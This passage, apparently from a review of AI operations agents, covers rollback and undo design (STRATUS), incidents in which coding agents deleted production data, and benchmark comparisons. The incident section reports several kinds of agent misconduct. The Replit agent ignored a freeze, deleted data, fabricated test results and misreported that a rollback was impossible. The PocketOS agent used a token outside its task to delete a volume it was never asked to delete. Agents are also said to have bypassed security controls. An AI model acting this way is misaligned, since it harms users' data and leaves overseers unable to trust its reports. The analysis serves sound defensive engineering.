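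Adding the database to the model would fix that error, but not errors caused by stale data. If the figure of 6,000 is ten minutes old and traffic has since risen to 7,500, the shift brings the load to 10,500. Measuring again just before the action helps, but traffic can still rise during the shift, so a safety margin is necessary even with fresh measurements.

A defective checker might count servers that are out for maintenance as available. Even if the calculation is right, the traffic controller might apply the new setting in only some places, so that the actual change differs from the one the checker approved.

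A check that stops most overloads is still worth having, but its approval can't replace monitoring the system after the change.

### Releasing the change in stages

The safest way to discover a mistake is to try the change on a small part of the system first. The plan for the checkout rollback was to change 5% of the servers, wait three minutes and then change the rest. How much such a trial reveals depends on the fault. If version 2.7 cuts loading times from three seconds to 0.2, thirty requests are plenty to show the improvement.

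A rare error is much harder to detect. Suppose the checkout receives 200 requests per minute. In three minutes, the changed servers handle about 30. If version 2.7 now fails on 1% of requests, the chance of seeing even one failure is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

Raising the chance to 95% takes about 300 requests, or half an hour, during which most shoppers still have a slow checkout. Changing 25% of the servers would provide the same evidence in six minutes but would expose five times as many shoppers to any new fault.

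Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect fixed waiting periods to become a bottleneck as AI-written code increases the number of releases. They want automated checks that can assess a release's health at machine speed. Faster analysis should help services with heavy traffic, but services with little traffic would still have to wait for enough requests to analyze.

The system also has to work during the change, not only before and after it. Bilal and colleagues write this as

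I(x_t) = 1 for every t from 0 to T,

where x_t is the state of the system at time t and I equals 1 when all the invariants hold. During the rollback, versions 2.7 and 2.8 run side by side. If version 2.8 saves shopping carts in a new format, a shopper whose next request goes to a server with version 2.7 may find an empty cart. Each version works by itself, but the mixture doesn't.

Health checks have to measure what users experience. In one STRATUS test, a service was running the wrong program. Kubernetes reported every component as healthy, yet 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS caught this because it checks whether the original alert has cleared, whether requests succeed, and whether the components are running. After it corrected the program, all 120 test requests succeeded.

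The Incident-Arena benchmark keeps sending traffic for three minutes after an agent declares an incident fixed. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent stayed within its scope and left protected data intact. A restart exposes a repair that exists only in a process's memory, because the repair is lost when the process stops. A company could use most of these checks after a real incident, although it might wait until traffic is low before restarting a service such as checkout.

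### STRATUS and its no-regression rule

If the health checks fail, something has to reverse the change. STRATUS, which researchers at the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM built, makes this part of every repair. Its four agents have separate jobs:

- The detection agent finds the failure.
- The diagnosis agent locates the faulty component and looks for the root cause.
- The mitigation agent plans a repair and executes it.
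- The undo agent restores the earlier state if the repair fails.

A state machine determines which agent runs next. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. The mitigation and undo agents can write, but they never write at the same time.

Chen and colleagues measure how bad a state s is by its severity,

μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L,

where A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service targets, L is the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w are positive. A complete crash, written ⊥, has infinite severity.

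The mitigation agent works in transactions. It saves the current state, s_pre, and executes a sequence of commands that leads to a new state, s_post. STRATUS commits the transaction, meaning that it keeps the changes, only if

s_post ≠ ⊥ and μ(s_post) ≤ μ(s_pre).

Otherwise, the undo agent restores s_pre. Chen and colleagues call the resulting property transactional no-regression. If s₀ is the state in which STRATUS first detected the failure, then every state s that other agents can see satisfies

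μ(s) ≤ μ(s₀).

The property holds at the start. Read actions don't change the state, a committed transaction can't raise the severity, and a failed one returns the system to a state that already satisfied the property, so the property holds after every step.

This depends on three assumptions:

- **One writer.** Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- **Faithful undo.** The undo agent restores the saved state exactly.
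- **Bounded transactions.** A transaction contains at most K commands. Chen and colleagues set K to 20 because success rates levelled off after about 15 steps in their tests.

STRATUS records each action on a stack, along with the earlier state of the component it changed, so that it can undo the newest action first. Restoring that state is fairly simple in Kubernetes, which continuously works to match what engineers have declared should be running. The undo agent mostly has to declare the old state again. STRATUS blocks actions that can't be undone or replaces them with ones that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

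### A failed repair and its undo

Suppose the shop uses STRATUS and the mitigation agent follows the stale runbook. The dry run accepts the new limit of 500 database connections because it is a valid setting. However, the checkout shares its database with payments, and that database allows only 300 connections. In this invented example, an alert adds 1 to the severity, a broken service target adds 3 and an unhealthy machine adds 2.

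| Time | Event | Alerts | Broken targets | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:12 | Mitigation agent saves the current state | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 14:13 | It raises the connection limit from 200 to 500 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 14:14 | It increases the checkout processes from 50 to 80 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 14:16 | Undo agent restores 50 processes, then the limit of 200 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 14:18 | Mitigation agent starts a rollback to version 2.7 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
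| 14:21 | The rollback is complete and pages load normally | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first repair raises the severity from 4 to 9, so STRATUS undoes it, which returns the severity to 4. The second repair, a rollback, lowers the severity to 0, so STRATUS commits it. The other agents see only the values 4, 4 and 0, and the no-regression property holds throughout.

Shoppers, however, couldn't pay for about two minutes, which was worse than the original slowdown. The property limits only the severity that remains after a transaction, so severity can still rise during one. In one of the paper's own examples, it reaches 30 before the undo agent returns it to 15. A company that adopts STRATUS should therefore also set a severity at which it aborts a transaction without waiting for the remaining commands.

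The severity score can also stay the same when a change replaces one fault with a worse one. If a change fixes the slow checkout but breaks payments, there may still be one alert and one broken target. The severity then stays at 4 and STRATUS commits the change, even though losing payments is much worse for a shop than having slow pages. Larger weights for critical services would reduce this problem.

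The proof also assumes that only agents change the system. In a real shop, traffic rises and falls regardless of what the agents do. A harmful change may seem to help because traffic is falling for the night, and a useful one may seem to fail because a sale has just started. Comparing changed and unchanged servers at the same time, as in a staged rollout, would avoid much of this confusion.

### What removing undo does

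Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks that inject faults into small cloud applications. They also tested versions that could retry without undoing failed repairs, or could make only one attempt. All of these results use GPT-4o:

| System | Repairs on AIOpsLab (13 problems) | Repairs on ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
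| STRATUS, one attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Best other agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, retries alone raised the number of solved problems from two to three, and adding undo raised it to nine. Chen and colleagues explain that each failed repair leaves the system in a worse state and makes the next repair harder. These results are the best evidence here that undo can help an agent succeed, not just limit the damage when it fails.

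Undo made no difference on ITBench because restarting the affected components cleared the alert in eight of the problems. This worked because the fault-injecting program no longer recognised the components after the restart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real configuration error or broken disk would still be there. The 50% result is therefore poor evidence that STRATUS can repair lasting faults, and the comparison is weak evidence of whether undo helps.

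The AIOpsLab result has limits too. Thirteen problems is a small sample, and the success rate ranged from 33.3% to 69.2% across five values of a setting that controls how random the model's output is. The main result comes from the best of those values.

STRATUS also took an average of 13.5 minutes on an AIOpsLab repair, compared with under four minutes for the best other agent. More than 80% of the problems took at least one retry, and more than 30% took at least five. A failed attempt does little harm in a test environment, but on a live checkout each one is tried out on real shoppers. A 13.5-minute repair is also about three times the monthly downtime that a 99.99% availability target permits.

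A lower limit on retries would reduce this exposure. STRATUS allows nine. *SHIELDS* (2026), whose agents fix insecure operating-system settings, allows three attempts per problem because further attempts brought diminishing returns. For a live service, calling an engineer after one or two failed repairs seems more reasonable than allowing nine retries, even if the system can undo its changes.

The STRATUS results do not establish how well this works in production. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that includes STRATUS, finds that the evidence for reliability practices such as rollback in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

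### Where undo fails

Deleted data is the clearest case of a change that is hard to undo. Weber, Wada and colleagues warned in *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning* (2012) that a few wrong calls to a cloud provider's software could delete a production disk volume. Moving files to a backup volume, as STRATUS does, works only if the agent's tools recognise the command as a deletion, and Chen and colleagues admit that their rules may miss some destructive actions. An ordinary backup may also be out of date. If the shop's last backup was at 13:00 and an agent deletes the order database at 14:15, restoring the backup loses 75 minutes of orders.

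Some effects reach outside the company's systems. While payments were failing at 14:15, the shop may have emailed customers to say that it had cancelled their orders. Restoring the connection limit doesn't recall those emails. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the same example of an effect that no program can reverse.

The usual remedy is compensation, which offsets an effect instead of erasing it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes the saga, an older database technique that divides a long task into steps and gives each one a compensating action. For example, a shop could refund a mistaken charge or send a second email to correct the first. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that compensation can fail too, and an apology won't bring back a customer who has already bought the item elsewhere.

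An agent also needs permission to compensate for its actions. If it may lower the checkout's version number but not raise it, it can roll back from version 2.8 to 2.7 but can't return to 2.8 if the rollback makes things worse. Whoever grants permission for an action should therefore at the same time grant permission to undo it.

Restoring an agent's own memory can cause it to repeat actions. Suppose an agent refunds a customer, crashes, and restarts from a copy of its memory saved before the refund. It has no record of the refund, so it issues another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that researchers have demonstrated such double payments. Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026), in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, recommend giving each action an identifier that stays the same when the agent repeats it, so that the payment provider can recognise the second request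 as a duplicate. This works only if the provider supports such identifiers and the agent's saved memory includes them.

Few designers have dealt with these problems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

An undo can also do harm if an engineer or another program has since changed the same setting. STRATUS uses a lock to prevent its own agents from writing at the same time, but the lock doesn't stop engineers or programs that don't use it. Suppose an engineer notices the database problem at 14:15 and sets the checkout's connection limit to 150 to protect payments. A minute later, the undo agent restores the saved value of 200 and overwrites the engineer's fix. The undo should run only if the setting still has the value the agent gave it; otherwise, a person should decide.

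The commit rule can miss damage that appears late. Had the mitigation agent stopped after raising the connection limit, the checkout might have sped up at once while the payment service still had enough connections. The alert would have cleared, the severity would have fallen to 0, and STRATUS would have committed the change. Payments might then have started failing at 14:30, when more shoppers arrived. STRATUS would treat this as a new incident with a new starting severity, and the no-regression property would not require it to restore the state at 14:12.

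A longer observation period catches more of these cases, but no practical one catches them all, because a problem such as a slow memory leak may take a day to bring down a server. The shop can at least keep the saved state after a commit and list the agent's recent changes first when the next incident begins.

Rolling back to an earlier version may also remove bug fixes and security patches added since, which Google calls the "Intervening Pull Request Problem". Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend feature flags, settings that switch off one piece of code without replacing the whole version. If the new database code in version 2.8 had a flag, the agent could turn off that faulty code and keep the rest of the version.

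A flag helps only if a developer added it before the release. Otherwise, Google wants AI to write and deploy a targeted repair, which it calls fixing forward. That keeps the other changes but puts new code into a service that is already failing, whereas version 2.7 was working until 14:00. For the slow checkout, rolling back to version 2.7 is probably still the better first step unless the agent can show that the rollback would remove something important. Before the rollback starts, a program can list every change between the two versions and mark the security fixes.

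## Cases in which agents damaged production systems

The people or companies involved have publicly described three cases between July 2025 and April 2026 in which an agent reportedly deleted part of a live system. Each account concerns a single agent, not a multi-agent system. All three agents were coding tools, although AWS engineers were using theirs to resolve an operational issue. The cases are relevant to operations agents because any agent that can delete a live database can do the same damage.

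### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community for people who build software businesses. In July 2025 he was testing the agent on Replit, a platform where customers describe an app and the agent writes it. He had worked with the agent for nine days, and both the app and its database were on Replit, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

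The agent had write access to the live database, and Lemkin tried to restrict the agent with instructions. He had declared a freeze on all changes and, according to SFist (2025), had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted the database anyway, without approval. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

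The agent then made recovery harder. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, it fabricated test results and wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that also reverses database changes. Lemkin tried it against the agent's advice and got his data back, according to Vanlightly.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, refunded Lemkin and promised to isolate the agent from production systems, according to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs. Until then, the freeze had been a request to the model that nothing outside the model enforced.

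### AWS and Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's agentic coding tool, make changes that interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours (Rosner-Uddin, 2026, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*). Amazon disputes who or what was at fault.

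Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. Such a change normally needs a second person's approval, but the engineers did not require it. Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon said the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

In its rebuttal, Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It describes the interruption as brief and extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 regions and prompting no customer inquiries. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

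The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Three employees said an earlier outage had involved Amazon Q Developer, an older AI tool. Amazon told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error" and that the earlier incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its later rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's two statements are consistent if the earlier incident affected only an internal system.

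The accounts of the December incident conflict less than they seem to. In its rebuttal, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources agree that the permissions and the missing second approval made the deletion possible. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But the role only made the deletion possible, and according to the sources, Kiro chose to do it. Nobody has shown whether an experienced engineer would have made the same choice. A company deciding how much autonomy to allow should count both the permissions and the agent's choice as causes.

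### PocketOS, April 2026

The most detailed first-hand account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS. Car rental companies use PocketOS's software to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the data's deletion to 24 April 2026.

The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which is a separate environment for testing. It ran into a credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it took these steps:

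1. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
2. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. According to its later explanation, it had guessed that this would affect only staging.
4. Railway's programming interface (API) carried out the request immediately, without asking for confirmation.

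The volume held the production database and its backups, so the deletion removed both. Crane says it took nine seconds.

The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

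Railway eventually recovered the database. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the company's account and says PocketOS has all its data back. Railway keeps offsite copies in case of disaster, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in its interface.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane, whose token covered his whole account, writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Railway says that it already offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that its setup process did not make the choice clear.

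However, a narrower token might not have protected the database. Limiting a token to a workspace or project does not restrict which actions it allows there. If Crane needed to change domains in the live project, a token for that project could presumably also have deleted the project's database.

Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API did not. Railway has now added the same 48-hour period to the API and also delays the deletion of backups. It plans to make it clearer what access each token gives.

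When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken. Replit's agent had written that it "panicked". These explanations are weak evidence of why the agents acted as they did. A model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other answer, and Replit's agent had been wrong about whether a rollback was possible. Railway's record of the request is much better evidence, but only of what the agent did.

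### Two later deletions

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July 2026. Backups restored only some of the data. Antipov presents the case as a lesson in the damage that unrestricted permissions can cause.

In October, an agent reportedly deleted the entire final cut of the upcoming season of *The Challenge*, a Swedish reality competition, according to *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* reports that the broadcaster postponed the premiere and that "hundreds of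 days" of work were lost.

If that work cannot be recovered, this may be the most damaging of the five deletions. But a television company's production server holds programmes still being made, so it may not be a live service that users depend on.

### Which controls failed

The three better-documented cases had several failures in common.

| Control | Replit | AWS | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Failed: the agent could delete the live database | Failed: the engineer's role was broader than expected | Failed: a token meant for domains could delete volumes |
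| Separation of test and production | Absent: development work could reach live data | Neither account covers it | Failed: a staging task reached the live volume |
| Approval | Absent: only a written instruction to the agent | Absent: no second person approved the change | Absent: the API asked for no confirmation |
| Backup | Worked: a rollback restored the data | Neither account explains the recovery | Failed at first: the backups were in the deleted volume |
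| Verification | Failed: the agent gave false reports | Neither account covers it | Absent: nothing checked which environment used the volume |
| Cheapest remedy | A separate database for development | A role that cannot delete live environments | A delay before deletions become final |

Permissions failed in every case, and at both AWS and PocketOS the people responsible had not realised how much access the agent had. A company can look for this problem before an accident by listing every credential that an agent could find, including those in files unrelated to its task, and testing what each one allows. PocketOS's agent found a credential in such a file.

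The easiest remedy for Replit would have been to give the agent a development database and no access to the live one. Replit could make this change once for all its customers. Requiring Lemkin to approve every change might also have worked, but over nine days of requests he might have started approving them without checking them carefully.

At AWS, removing the role's permission to delete live environments would have stopped the deletion without slowing other work. Mandatory peer review, by contrast, takes a second engineer's time whenever someone needs production access. But Amazon had already misconfigured one role, so it had good reason not to rely on roles alone. It could also require a second person's approval specifically for deleting an environment. Deletions should rarely be necessary, and a reviewer is more likely to question such a drastic action than a plausible but wrong restart.

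A delay before deletion would have been the most cost-effective safeguard for PocketOS. Crane contacted Railway publicly within ten minutes, so with a 48-hour delay he could have cancelled the deletion and probably restored service the same afternoon. Railway only has to store the data for two more days, and the delay also protects customers from their own mistakes and from anyone who steals a token. A short outage would still have occurred unless the token had been unable to delete volumes or a check had blocked the request.

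Backups would have limited the damage only if the agent could not delete them. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends keeping the means of recovery outside the failure domain, the set of things that one fault can destroy together. Lemkin and Crane both had prompt warnings in place, but Jarmak points out that such a warning does not remove any of an agent's capabilities.

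### What the cases cannot show

These cases show that agents can cause serious damage, but not how often they do. The cases became public because Lemkin and Crane posted about them and AWS employees spoke to a newspaper. A company has little reason to publicize a deleted database that it restored in ten minutes, or the many changes that agents made without a problem.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The list doesn't show how often agents cause such damage, because nobody has published the total number of changes they made in that time. If they made a million, the list would represent one accident in about 5,300 changes, but if they made a billion, it would be one in about 5.3 million. The list is also surely incomplete, and Cyera sells products that protect companies from such accidents.

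Few sources publish counts of agents' routine work. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the Kiro triage agent's tool calls were read-only, but does not report how often the other 3.1% went wrong.

To judge whether agents are more dangerous than people, a company would have to compare their accidents per change on changes of similar difficulty. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures for that comparison.

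People and ordinary software also cause outages, including some much larger than these. According to Google's report on its June 2025 cloud outage, quoted by Willison, someone added a policy containing blank fields, the system copied it around the world within seconds, and the software that read it crashed repeatedly. The hosting company Heroku took 23 hours to resolve a global outage that began with an automatic operating-system update, according to The Pragmatic Engineer (2025). These examples don't show that agents are safer, because the number of ordinary changes is also unknown.

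It can also be hard to decide which outages to count. Amazon's retail site had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, and one of them kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours (Fortune). Amazon said AI's only role was to give inaccurate advice that one engineer followed. That incident would probably count as harm from AI tools, but not as a harmful action by an agent.

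The cases provide even less evidence about multi-agent systems. None of the five accounts describes agents misleading one another or making conflicting changes. None describes the kind of accident Hochstein expects, in which repeated repairs make an outage worse; each deletion seems to have done its damage quickly. The absence of such cases is only weakly reassuring, because most companies have not yet let teams of agents change live systems unsupervised.

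Hochstein discusses a different kind of accident, in which agents at OpenAI used previously unknown software flaws to get past security controls, causing security incidents there and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Narrower permissions are a weaker defence against an agent that can bypass them. The agents at Replit, AWS and PocketOS instead used access that people had given them or left within reach.

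### The outages of November 2026

A series of outages in November 2026 shows how easily people can suspect AI before anyone has established a cause. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, describe failures within a single week:

- **11 November.** Microsoft's email and other workplace services failed worldwide.
- **13 November.** A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours.
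- **16 November.** A software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments.
- **17 November.** Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages.

The government and the companies reported no evidence that these outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. In a separate event, attackers breached an unclassified system at the Central Intelligence Agency.

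AI was indirectly connected to the NSA's outage. AI tools had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems did not "come back up" after this patching. This connection does not mean that an agent installed the fixes.

Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from "AI / agents". The suspicion was not absurd, since the company runs operations agents on its own services. But its later findings describe an ordinary software failure. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), published on 20 November, a hidden Windows defect made the servers that handle connections to its email service stop responding under heavy load. Three conditions together triggered it:

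- Planned maintenance had reduced capacity.
- Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved to the same servers.
- North American traffic was at its peak.

Microsoft says its systems could normally handle all three at once. When servers failed, the service automatically redistributed traffic. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) reports that a system meant to contain the failure also did not work, and that the disruption spread across Microsoft's global infrastructure.

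An operations agent could have caused the same outage by proposing to move the Teams traffic that day. A gate that checked the proposal against the servers' expected capacity would probably have approved it, because nobody knew about the defect.

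## Comparisons with non-agentic systems

An agent that can damage a live database, as agents at Replit and PocketOS did, is worth using only if it is better than a simpler alternative. That alternative, the non-agentic baseline, has no agent loop and could be an engineer working unaided, a fixed script, or a language model that answers once. Researchers and companies have chosen different baselines, so they are often answering different questions.

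### What each baseline can establish

Suppose the online shop's engineers usually need 40 minutes to end a checkout slowdown, but only 30 with an agent's help. The agent collects data, interprets it, and uses the result to decide what to collect next. Any of these steps could have saved the ten minutes. If a script that posts the same graphs to the incident page also brings the time down to 30 minutes, the language model saved no time beyond what the script saves.

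| Baseline | What a better result for the agent suggests | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| People unaided | The tool as a whole helps | Whether a script or dashboard would help as much |
| Fixed script | A model's judgement improves on steps written in advance | Whether one model call on the script's output would be enough |
| Single model call | Gathering evidence step by step helps | Whether the gain is worth the extra time and cost |
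| Single RAG pipeline | Searching repeatedly, or querying live systems, helps | Whether better retrieval would do the same |
| One agent, compared with several | Dividing the work helps | Whether the company needed agents at all |

Even a suitable baseline can mislead if it differs from the agent in other ways that affect the result, known as confounders. The choice of model is an important one. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) tested how well ten combinations of agent program and model found faults. With the same model, the best agent programs scored within two percentage points of each other, while changing the model made about five times as much difference. A company that adopts agents and a newer model in the same month could therefore easily credit the agents with an improvement that came from the model.

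### MOYA against a RAG pipeline

MontyCloud had a natural baseline for MOYA, the single RAG pipeline that it replaced. Parthasarathy and colleagues compared the two in a development environment. Product managers and cloud experts at the company helped write 26 prompts about costs, dashboards, notifications and general cloud operations. A language model then produced ten variations of each, for a total of 260. The experts also wrote reference answers, and four automatic measures scored how closely each system's answers matched them:

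- **ROUGE-1** counts the single words that the two texts share.
- **BLEU** counts shared sequences of words.
- **METEOR** also counts words with the same stem or a similar meaning.
- **BERTScore** compares the words' embeddings, so it can recognise a paraphrase.

| Measure | RAG pipeline | MOYA |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.321 | 0.448 |
| BLEU | 0.102 | 0.221 |
| METEOR | 0.265 | 0.423 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.854 | 0.867 |
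| BERTScore recall | 0.834 | 0.869 |
| BERTScore F1 (combines the two) | 0.843 | 0.868 |

MOYA scored higher on every measure. BERTScore recall rose more than precision, so MOYA's answers seem to have improved mainly by including more of what the experts had included. This fits MontyCloud's complaint that the old pipeline gave incomplete answers.

Eight employees, four product managers and four platform engineers, also tried the systems with their own prompts. They logged 22 issues with the RAG pipeline and 15 with MOYA. MOYA misrouted fewer questions, and most of its issues were formatting errors, which the team later reduced by rewriting the agents' prompts. MOYA also responded faster but used more tokens.

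These results are weaker than they look. The 260 prompts are not independent, because a system that has the right cost data will probably do well on all ten wordings of a question about costs. If ρ is the correlation between scores on variations of the same prompt, the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information is roughly

260 / (1 + 9ρ).

With ρ at 0.8, the effective sample size is about 32. The gains in METEOR and BLEU are probably too large to be due to chance, but the study covers about 26 questions, not 260.

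The count of issues is less convincing. If the 37 issues were independent and the testers used both systems equally, two equally error-prone systems would still produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 22 about 32% of the time (two-sided p = 0.32). The testers also chose their own prompts, so one system may have received harder questions.

An answer with a higher text-overlap score isn't necessarily safer to follow. Suppose the reference answer for the slow checkout is "roll back the checkout to version 2.7". The answer "roll back the checkout to version 2.8" contains six of its seven words, for a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.86, but following it would leave the faulty version running. "Return checkout to the previous release" is correct but contains only three of the seven words, so it scores 0.43.

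MOYA was also the second system the team built. Besides adding agents, the team separated the data sources, reorganised the code and removed the dependence on one vendor's models. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that better code may explain the faster responses, and they don't report using the same model in both systems. A fairer baseline would have been a rewritten RAG pipeline with the same data sources and a classifier to choose between them. This would be close to MOYA, which normally uses a classifier to send each question to one agent.

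The researchers say that MOYA balances autonomy with the necessary human control. Their evaluation does not test this, because the six agents only retrieve and report information and could not make a change for a person to approve or stop. The study is reasonable evidence that MontyCloud improved how it answers customers' questions, but weak evidence that using several agents caused the improvement. It provides no evidence about letting agents change infrastructure.

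### Drammeh's 348 trials

Drammeh's study compares one prompt with a chain of three. Each "agent" in the study is a single call to a language model with its own prompt, and none calls tools in a loop. The chain, which Drammeh calls a multi-agent system, gave actionable recommendations in 100% of trials, while the single prompt did so in 1.7%.

The 348 trials consist of three conditions with 116 trials each:

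- **Manual analysis.** A program drew times from a distribution with an average of 120 seconds, which came from practitioners' estimates. No engineers took part. This condition produced no recommendations, so it scored zero for quality.
- **Single agent.** One model call had to diagnose the incident, recommend actions and assess their risks.
- **Multi-agent system.** One call diagnosed the incident, another used that diagnosis to plan a repair, and a third assessed the plan's risks. An ordinary program combined the answers.

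Every model call used TinyLlama, which has about one billion parameters and is far weaker than the models companies use for operations. Every trial used the same incident, in which a login service starts to fail on 45% of requests after the release of version 2.4.0. The correct response is to roll back to version 2.3.0 and check the database's connection pool.

A program scored each set of recommendations with the formula

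DQ = 0.4V + 0.3S + 0.3R.

DQ stands for decision quality. V is the share of actions that are technically possible, S measures how specific they are, and R measures how many words they share with the known solution. Drammeh calls a result actionable if DQ is above 0.5.

| System | V | S | R | DQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.000 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.403 |
| Multi-agent system | 1.000 | 0.557 | 0.417 | 0.692 |

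Both systems get 0.4 for proposing possible actions, so the result depends on S and R. The program gives a high S to actions that contain version numbers, exact commands or service names. The multi-agent system's repair-planning prompt asks for specific commands and version numbers, while the single agent's prompt asks for specific commands but not version numbers. In the prompts the paper prints, version 2.3.0 appears in the background given to the multi-agent system's risk assessor but not in the single agent's prompt. If those prompts are complete, the single agent could only have guessed which version to return to.

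The formula can also reward a disastrous recommendation. "Delete the auth-service database" is technically possible, so V is 1. It names a service, so S is 0.67. It shares two of the known solution's nine words, enough for an R of 0.25. Its DQ is

0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.25 ≈ 0.68,

which counts as actionable and is almost as high as the multi-agent system's average.

All 116 multi-agent trials received exactly the same score. Drammeh sees this as a sign that the system is ready for production, but the trials all used one incident and show only how the system handles it. Drammeh acknowledges this limit, as well as the lack of human ratings and the possibility that the gap may narrow with larger models. The trials may show that a very small model performs better with three short requests than with one long one, although the differences between the prompts make even this uncertain.

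A better test would give the single call the same facts and the same request for version numbers, use many different incidents, and have engineers rate the answers without knowing which system produced them.

### One model call against an agent

Two studies come closer to isolating the agent loop. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on the same alerts in three setups. In the baseline, the model also received a complete map of the system and answered in one pass. In the other two, it worked as an agent that explored the map with tools, either deciding each step as it went or writing a plan first. The researchers ran 48,000 simulated failures in all.

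The results for Qwen 3 32B, which was the best of the six models at complete diagnoses, show how often its top three answers included one with both the right location and the right type of fault:

| Method | MicroSS application | Online Boutique application |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, no tools | 36% | 7.4% |
| Agent that decides each step as it goes | 35% | 8.8% |
| Agent that plans first | 30% | 6.1% |

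The agent loop made little difference to this model but made the smallest one, Llama 3.2, much less accurate. On MicroSS, Llama 3.2's top three answers included the right location 31% of the time in one pass, but only 5% of the time when it had to plan first. Agents did improve one result for Llama 3.3, which described a possible route for the fault through the system in as much as 78% of cases, up from 61%. A route counts as possible if it exists on the map, whether or not the fault took it.

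*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and found a clear benefit from the loop. The study tested several kinds of system on the same 90 incidents and averaged the results over three mid-priced models: GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. The figures show how often each system's first answer named the faulty component.

| System | First answer correct |
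|---|---|
| Codex, a general coding agent | 77% |
| One model call on evidence collected by a program | 65% |
| Five published agents designed for root-cause analysis | 16–53% |
| Statistical and causal methods without a language model | 6–39% |
| Random choice | 5.5% |

The fixed program and single model call achieved most of what the best agent did. An agent that could write its own analysis code scored about 12 percentage points higher, which is a worthwhile gain if diagnosis is what delays a repair.

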